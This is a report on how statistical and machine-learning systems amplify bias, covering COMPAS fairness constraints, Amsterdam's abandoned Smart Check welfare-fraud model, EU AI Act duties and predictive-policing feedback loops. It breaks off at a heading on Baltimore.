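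The effect in the science tests was much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to mark five questions from a Californian state test. They used only a small sample of the answers, to imitate the shortage of data that test designers usually face. Averaged over ten training runs, the model widened the existing gaps by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, an increase of 3% to 9%. English learners with top marks supplied less than 1% of all answers, so they had little influence on the average loss. The model appears to have learned what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent writers, and then marked down English learners who knew as much science but wrote differently.

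A single total may not show where the bias comes from. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined a system that labels both the objects and the people in photographs. In the data, 70% of pictures with a keyboard showed a man, but in the system's labels the figure was 83%. The increase came from labelling too many of the people beside keyboards as men. The system under-reported keyboards in pictures of men, so a developer would have needed to correct how it labelled people rather than how it detected keyboards.

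Wang and Russakovsky also point out that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification by definition. The measure uses the data as its standard, so a system that faithfully copies an unjust pattern gets a perfect score. They therefore consider the measure a poor guide to whether a system distributes resources fairly.

### A 2026 test on the COMPAS data

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested whether common models amplify the bias in the COMPAS records. They first compared people whose records were similar apart from race, and estimated that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, depending on the method. Because COMPAS's formula is a trade secret, they then trained a logistic regression, the standard type of statistical model COMPAS reportedly uses, and compared its predictions with the data.

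In the data, a high-risk rating was 2.07 times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and in the model's predictions it was 2.66 times as common. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report this as a fall in the "disparate impact ratio" from 0.48 to 0.38, where 1 would mean equal rates. They describe the change as a 21% increase in bias, because the distance from 1 grew from 0.52 to 0.62. The ratio for Hispanic people also fell, from 0.59 to 0.52.

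Their measure rests on demographic parity, the principle that a system should give favourable outcomes to every group at the same rate. American employment guidelines use a related rule of thumb that one group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of another's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that both of their ratios, 0.48 and 0.38, fall far below 0.8. But these are the inverses of 2.07 and 2.66, so they compare rates of high-risk ratings, the unfavourable outcome. In a later part of the study, a standard model rated 65% of Black people and 87% of others as low risk, a ratio of 0.75, which narrowly fails the 80% rule.

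A larger difficulty is that the model learned to predict the COMPAS score itself, not whether someone was arrested again. The test therefore shows that a second model exaggerated the racial gap in COMPAS's scores, which is good evidence that ordinary training can amplify a disparity. It can't show how much COMPAS amplified the disparity in the arrest records behind its scores, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai draw that conclusion.

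An earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou found a similar effect in American mortgage lending. They trained a model on past lending decisions, which already disadvantaged Black applicants, and the model increased that bias by over 13%.

### Moving the cut-off

Since a cut-off can create much of the disparity, one remedy is to move it. Wang and Russakovsky tried this on the photograph system, which had labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. They raised the cut-off until the shares matched, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A more elaborate method, which constrained the system's predictions to resemble the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021.

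The change worked because the system was predicting "man" too often overall. It would do nothing in the example with rates of 60% and 40%, where the most accurate rule already predicts yes for half of all people, which is the correct total. Matching the rate within each group would remove the amplification. But if nothing else distinguished the people in a group, someone would have to predict yes for a random 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and accuracy would fall from 60% to 52%.

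Drawing lots separately for each person also produces the intended shares only on average. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* proves that, for combining accuracy with the right overall shares, deciding cases together is better than any method that decides each one independently. A joint rule can fix the number of positive answers in advance and give them to the most likely cases.

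Another possibility is to set a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova suggests that this may sometimes be the best way to bring error rates closer together, although PPVs would no longer be equal. Suppose a score had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups of the earlier example. A flagged person would then have a 68% chance of a new arrest in the group with the higher base rate and a 59% chance in the other. Two people with the same estimated risk could also be treated differently because of their group, which is the objection Coots and colleagues made to separate thresholds for lung cancer scans. Separate cut-offs may also break laws against using race in decisions.

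### Changing the loss

Developers can also act earlier, by adding a penalty for disparity to the loss. In the simplest version, the model minimises its error rate plus λ times the gap between the groups' rates of positive answers, where the developer chooses λ. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, the most accurate rule has an error rate of 0.4 and a gap of 1, for a total of 0.4 + λ. Saying yes to everyone has an error rate of 0.5 and no gap, for a total of 0.5. Once λ exceeds 0.1, the model therefore says yes to everyone, which achieves parity but lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

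Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied fairness constraints to the COMPAS data by reweighting and relabeling the training records in many different ways, producing a series of models with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. One run aimed for demographic parity and another for equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The models learned from COMPAS's ratings, and accuracy was measured as agreement with those ratings. Under demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for others. Under equalized odds, it fell only from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose slightly for others.

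They also checked the models against later arrests, using a corrected version of ProPublica's data. The table gives the results as percentages calculated from their counts. The two standard models come from separate runs.

| Model | Black people flagged | Others flagged | Correct for Black people | Correct for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% | 0% | 58% | 71% |
| Standard model, parity run | 35% | 13% | 73% | 76% |
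| Demographic parity | 2% | 1% | 59% | 72% |
| Standard model, equalized odds run | 48% | 22% | 75% | 78% |
| Equalized odds | 25% | 10% | 74% | 78% |

The parity model flagged 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others. It equalised the groups by flagging almost nobody, and was barely more accurate than a rule that released everybody. Wrong flags fell from 90 to 3, but the model failed to flag 421 of the 441 people who were arrested again.

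The equalized odds model is more useful. It roughly halved the number of flags in both groups with almost no loss of accuracy, because it avoided about as many wrong flags as it missed extra new arrests. But it did not fully equalise the error rates as measured by arrests. Among people without a new arrest, it wrongly flagged 8% of Black people and 3% of others, probably because it had been balancing errors measured against COMPAS's ratings.

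Giving a neglected group more weight in the loss is a gentler approach, and copying its examples in the training data has the same effect. Wang and colleagues tried this with the English learners' few top-scoring answers, but it did not help reliably. Amplification rose from 1.6 to 2.0 points on one question. Copies add no new information about how such pupils write. The team got better results by having a language model rewrite other pupils' top answers in the style of English learners and adding 20 of these for each question. Amplification fell on four of the five questions, including from 1.4 to 0.5 points on one, with no clear loss of accuracy. This method depends on separating an answer's content from its style, which would be harder to justify for an essay graded partly on its writing.

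### Arrest records and human judges

These figures for accuracy and error depend on arrests, an imperfect proxy for crime. In 2015, American police solved 46% of the violent crimes and 19.4% of the property crimes known to them, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Many of the people whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have reoffended without being arrested. Uneven policing could distort even the difference in base rates. If 60% of each group reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, as they were in Broward County. The reoffending and arrest rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

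This is the basis of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument. They cite evidence that Black and White Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often. If arrests overstate Black defendants' risk, a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime. In that case, the lost accuracy would not harm the public. The argument is sound in principle, since changing the hospital score's label removed most of its bias. But a constraint helps only if it corrects by about the right amount. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai had no record of actual offending to check this against, and the parity model flagged almost no one, which looks like a large overcorrection.

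The choice of fairness measure also depends on whether the recorded difference between groups is real. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) proves that a model with demographic parity cannot amplify a disparity, whatever the truth about the groups. A model with equalized odds has that guarantee only if the recorded outcomes are correct. This gives people who distrust arrest records a reason to prefer parity, but those who think the recorded difference is at least partly real will object that parity forces a court to treat unequal risks as equal. Chouldechova considers parity suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting recidivism, and leaves it out of her analysis.

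A court that stops using a score still has to decide whom to release, so the practical alternative is a judge's unaided decision. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which statistical tools predict more accurately than professionals, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines. COMPAS, however, is only about 65% accurate, which is close to what people with no expertise in criminal justice achieve, according to research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that biased software does harm on a larger scale than a biased judge, and that courts would disadvantage minorities less without the software. But their experiment compared a model with COMPAS's ratings, not with judges' unaided decisions.

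Evidence about judges is mixed too. In Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than White defendants with the same score. Strictly following the scores would have sent far fewer people to prison, with a small increase in recidivism. It would also have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to those of older people. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than older defendants at the same risk level, whereas being young usually raises a risk score. In Broward County, people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score. Many judges seem to regard youth as a reason for leniency, which a score that predicts only recidivism cannot reflect.

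## Amsterdam's corrected welfare-fraud model

Researchers tested most of the remedies for the hospital and recidivism scores on stored data, after biased versions were already in use. Amsterdam instead looked for bias in a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check and corrected it before letting the model screen real applicants. The corrected model passed the city's chosen fairness test on past applications. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

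In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

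Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021.

### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works out the effect of each input separately and then adds the effects together. With 15 inputs, the basic formula is:

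score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one input into points for or against an investigation. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. Training starts with flat curves and cycles through the inputs many times, adjusting one curve slightly at each step to reduce the remaining error. The first part of the formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

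Suppose b is −0.4, and an applicant gets 0.5 points for an earlier benefit claim, 0.3 for having several addresses on file, −0.1 for assets and 0 for the other inputs. Including b, the total is 0.3 and the score is 0.57, so the application goes to an investigator. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.50 and the application would go through as usual. These points are invented, but officials could read the real ones off the model.

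The inputs to the city's model included earlier benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnic background. But if recent migrants have lived at more addresses, a curve that adds points for each address will raise their scores, and an official won't be able to see the link to migration from the curve.

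The city trained the model, Smart Check, on about 3,400 past investigations. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Because of these selective labels, the model learned to tell well-founded suspicions from unfounded ones, but its job was to screen everybody. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective, which left room for label bias.

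### Choosing which error to equalise

The city compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

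The model looks biased against non-Dutch people in every row except the last, where flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch people and 47% of the Dutch people in this sample were worth investigating. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the sample was probably not typical of everyday applications.

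The city decided to equalise the percentage of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm the people investigated, and that every group should bear an equal share of this burden. They rejected another measure, the percentage of flags that are wrong, because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

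A model that wrongly flags the same share of two groups can still put people with nothing to investigate at greater risk in one group than in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in this sample, a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would have faced a 35% risk of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch person in the same position. The risks differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate. The difference would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, because nearly everyone in both groups has nothing to investigate.

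### Reweighting the records

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then checked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct these disparities.

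They chose reweighting, which changes how much each record counts in the loss but leaves the records and labels unchanged. The standard method compares the number of records with each combination of nationality and label to the number expected if the two were unrelated. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented records.

| Type of record | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
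| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Each weight is the number in the "unrelated" column divided by the actual number. A model that knew only nationality would predict a probability of 0.4 for Western people and 0.6 for non-Western people without the weights, and 0.5 for both with them. Smart Check never received nationality as an input, but weighting also makes other inputs less useful to the model if they help only because they correlate with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

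On past applications, reweighting made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged almost equal, as the city wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

The team did not try to correct the bias against men, which persisted. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

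Reweighting also has the weakness that it can affect wrong flags only indirectly. It balances the labels in old records, and any effect on later errors depends on who applies and how their circumstances relate to the 15 inputs. The team could check the result on past applications, but only live applications would show whether it lasted.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The city stated in that entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

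The pilot results the journalists obtained supported neither statement. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had built the model to reduce them, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers chose.

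The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers rests on a comparison with an earlier period.

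All the accounts agree that the city could not show the model was fair. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023. Some of the team wanted another 12 months for testing and refinement, but the city council supported his decision.

### Why the correction failed

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low, given that suspicious cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. For a rough calculation, suppose half the training cases and 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and nothing else differed. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. Among live applications, the starting odds are 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, instead of 1. The same score then means odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096,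 which is a probability of only 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

Raising the threshold would have cut the number of investigations but missed more errors. It might not have removed the bias, because a threshold that is too low produces more wrong flags in every group, which doesn't explain why the gaps between groups reversed.

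A change in the applicants could explain the reversals. The team had fitted its weights to old investigations and tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. If the inputs were less closely tied to nationality by 2023, the same weights could have overcorrected. This explanation fits the reversal for nationality better than the one for gender, since the team had not tried to correct for gender. But reweighting had already unintentionally changed the results for parents, so it may have affected women too.

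Chance could also explain the gap, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing rates of wrong flags. If half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. If it had wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, for example, the counts would be 88 and 72. A difference at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the true rates were equal. This supports the city's description of its analysis as inconclusive. Chance may also have helped the corrected model look fair on past applications, which makes that earlier success less convincing.

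The labels may also have affected the measurements of bias. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided that the application hadn't deserved investigation. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than other people, more of the flags on those groups would count as mistakes, whether a caseworker or a model had made them. The city found this pattern among its caseworkers' flags, so the pilot may partly have measured the investigators' habits, though the published figures can't show whether it did.

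Those figures have other limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran, returning totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the corrected model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they don't show whether de Zwart's concern about migrant women was justified.

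### The process it was meant to replace

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than people of other nationalities. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it returned to the caseworkers' process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

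Berkers has a point, because stopping the pilot did nothing for the women whom caseworkers wrongly flag. The case for stopping is that the pilot gave no clear evidence that Smart Check would treat them better. By the journalists' figures, Smart Check would also have put more people under investigation.

Some critics objected to the project regardless of how well the model worked. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included people on benefits, told the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data about everyone. They considered the existing process discriminatory too. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the experiment. It later estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.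 A city councillor suggested that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Amsterdam has since taken a small step in that direction. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes a system, in use since July 2025, that identifies eligible requests for municipal tax relief. A person makes the final decision. If the system misses an eligible request, staff still have to consider it, whereas a wrong flag from Smart Check could lead to a home visit.

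### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam also used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists tested the model themselves and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model's inputs included recipients' clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

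Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified these biases before using the model, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That seems right for an input such as fluency in Dutch. Such a review would have helped less in Amsterdam, which had already removed the obvious problem inputs and saw the bias only in the results. Rotterdam could have learned a great deal from a basic test on its stored data, but Amsterdam needed a live trial, probably a larger one than it ran.

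### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Smart Check advised on whom to investigate and did not decide who was eligible, but it would probably still have counted as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the risk that a faulty system may single people out for further inspections as one reason for the classification. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals, and Smart Check scored people on their personal circumstances.

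Tax relief is not an essential benefit under the draft guidelines, so Amsterdam's newer tool would fall outside this category. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

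Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, and prevent or correct it. The original Act let these developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment makes testing easier by extending that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

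These rules would have required Rotterdam to run the kind of test it never ran. They would have changed less in Amsterdam, which had already assessed the risks, tested for bias, corrected the model and kept people in charge of final decisions. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness a city should equalise, or how many live cases it needs before it can trust the result.

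## Predictive policing and data collected where police are sent

Amsterdam's model learned from cases that caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. Predictive policing software also influences the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. The software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find there become data for later forecasts. If police start with too many records from one neighbourhood, the loop can both preserve that inherited bias and cause over-commitment, drawing more and more patrols there while other places go unchecked.

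### The PredPol forecast

Much of the research concerns PredPol, software that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that burglars often return to the same streets, so one crime makes another nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested this forecast with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, and calculates a crime rate for each box:

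λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the predicted number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the box's long-run background rate. The sum has one term for each past crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. A new crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω.

Suppose θ is 0.3, ω is 0.1 per day, and two boxes have background rates of 0.02 and 0.04 crimes a day. A burglary in the quieter box raises its forecast by 0.03, to 0.05. It now ranks above the other box and stays there for about four days. (These numbers are invented.)

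The formula uses the type, time and place of recorded crimes, and no information about race. But it predicts recorded crimes, which are an imperfect proxy for crime itself. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, officers received the 24 top-ranked boxes in their district for each shift and patrolled them between calls.

### An urn with two colours of ball

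*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a simple mathematical model. One officer covers two areas, North and South. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in North and a black ball for each one in South. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to patrol the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

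The officer in this model has no prejudice and finds crime at each area's true rate. At first, patrols are the only source of records.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, they should get equal numbers of patrols. But Ensign and colleagues show that in the urn model, North's share of patrols settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, the final share has about a 95% chance of being between 57% and 63%. So if North has more records only because police used to spend more time there, the imbalance will probably last indefinitely, however much new data the police collect.

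Suppose crime rates differ slightly, so that a patrol finds a crime 11% of the time in North and 10% of the time in South. Each crime found in a district makes another patrol there more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in their model, North eventually gets all the patrols.

Whether sending every patrol to North is a mistake depends on the goal. In this model, a patrol is always more likely to find a crime in North, so an officer who only wanted to find as many crimes as possible should always go there. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime, which would be about 52% for North. This makes more sense if repeated patrols of the same streets find less each time, as they probably do, and in that case sending everyone to North is over-commitment.

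### How long the runaway takes

The proof describes the result after an unlimited number of patrols but doesn't show how many it takes to get close to that result. This report's own calculation, which follows, ignores chance and treats the number of balls as growing smoothly. In proportion to its size, North's count always grows 1.1 times as fast as South's, so North's count is proportional to South's count raised to the power 1.1. If the counts start equal and South's grows by a factor of g, the ratio of North's count to South's becomes g^0.1.

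For North to get 90% of patrols, the ratio of North's count to South's must reach 9, so South's count must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. With 100 starting records in each area and one patrol a day, this would take nearly 90 billion years. After about 50 years, North would be getting 56% of patrols instead of the correct 52%. The runaway does occur, but it is far too slow to matter with these crime rates and this rule for choosing patrols.

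The drift is faster if old records disappear. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight and uses a limited period of data, so in their simulations Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with 1% probability each round. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the urn would then hold only about ten balls. The average drift from an even split to 90% would take roughly 2,300 rounds, or six years of daily patrols. With so few balls, however, luck would matter more than the small difference in crime, and the patrols could easily settle on South.

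Larger differences in crime rates between areas speed up the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving almost all of them.

The rule for choosing patrols matters most. Suppose North has more crime, but South starts with 11 records to North's 10, and police always go to the area with the most records. Every patrol goes to South from the start, only South's count can grow, and the police never discover that North has more crime. Software that sends officers to a fixed number of top-ranked boxes is closer to this rule than to drawing balls from an urn, although its rankings also change with crimes that residents report.

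### Crimes that residents report

Residents call the police from places where no officer is on patrol, which gives the system some information that doesn't depend on its own decisions. To include this, Ensign and colleagues add balls for reported crimes in both areas every day. In the long run, North's share of patrols, x, must equal its share of new records. If w is the weight given to residents' reports, and 1 − w the weight given to crimes that officers find, then for rates of 11% and 10%:

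x/(1 − x) = 1.1 × [w + (1 − w)x] / [w + (1 − w)(1 − x)]

The table gives the solutions for this example and for the two Oakland areas, where the ratio of crime rates is 1.31 instead of 1.1. The last row shows the correct shares.

| Weight on residents' reports | North's share of patrols | Busier Oakland area's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
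| 100% | 52% | 57% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports reduce the error without removing it, but once reports have half the weight, only one to three percentage points of error remain. The loop should therefore be weak for burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims, and strong for drug possession, which they mostly discover themselves.

Patrols may also add few records of their own. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe a Pittsburgh trial in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests.

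These calculations assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and cite considerable evidence against it.

### Correcting the data before the forecast

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to North, officers will find nine times as many crimes there as in South even when the crime rates are equal. To offset this, the police would discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in North and 10% of those they find in South. The chance that a day produces a record that is kept is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in North, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in South. Because the multiplier is the same, the records grow in proportion to each area's crime rate.

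A less wasteful version keeps every record but gives less weight to those from areas police visit more often. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. Reports from residents don't need thinning, because they don't depend on where police went.

A police department could apply this filter without seeing the software's code, since the filter changes only the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it by running PredPol's forecast on the Oakland data 300 times, each for a simulated year. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct level.

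The filter can't help in areas that police never patrol, because those areas have no discovered crimes to reweight. If police always choose the top-ranked places, the filter would need to be combined with some patrols elsewhere.

Officers may also change their habits in ways the filter doesn't account for. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh described an officer who starts concentrating on part of a town after seeing many forecasts for it. If these extra visits are missing from the patrol plan, the filter will discard too few records.

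### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which did much to start the public argument about PredPol. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide an estimate of drug use that doesn't depend on the police. By that estimate, drug use was fairly similar across racial groups. But according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard as in other areas.

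Lum and Isaac ran the published version of PredPol's algorithm on these records. According to a summary by the American Mathematical Society, the forecasts would have targeted Black people about twice as often as White people, and people of other races one and a half times as often as White people. This disparity appeared even when extra patrols led to no extra arrests, so it came from the old records. When Lum and Isaac added arrests in the targeted places, they also found a feedback loop.

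PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or drug crimes. Lum answered part of this in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, explaining that the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. The objection about drug crime still stands, and drug crime is where the feedback loop should be strongest. The simulation shows what would happen if a department used the software on drug records. It doesn't show that any department did, or how the software would work with burglaries.

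### Unreported crime in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether using only victims' reports would make the forecasts fair. They used a survey that asked about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. From the answers, they simulated the crimes in each district, removed the unreported ones, and ran a forecast similar to PredPol's on the rest.

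The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting, towards districts with high reporting and high or medium crime. The arithmetic is simple. A district with 100 crimes and a reporting rate of 20% produces 20 records, while one with 60 crimes and a reporting rate of 50% produces 30, so it ranks higher despite having less crime. (These figures are invented.)

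Akpinar and colleagues simulated the crimes with the same kind of model they used for the forecasts, so a poor fit between the model and the crimes can't explain much of the error. The simulated patrols didn't affect the records, which rules out a feedback loop. The remaining explanation is label bias, as in the hospital score.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Xie and Lauritsen in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations, although many people would expect the least reporting in Black neighbourhoods in the United States. Reporting also varies by type of crime, with Americans reporting about 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Low reporting can leave a neighbourhood with too little police protection, which is a different harm from too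 many patrols.

In principle, a city could divide its records by local reporting rates, but few have the data to do this. The main American survey covers around 95,000 households but publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests a more modest check, comparing each area's pattern of records with that of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to examine the records before making forecasts from them, though it doesn't show how many crimes are missing.

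### Forecasts and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

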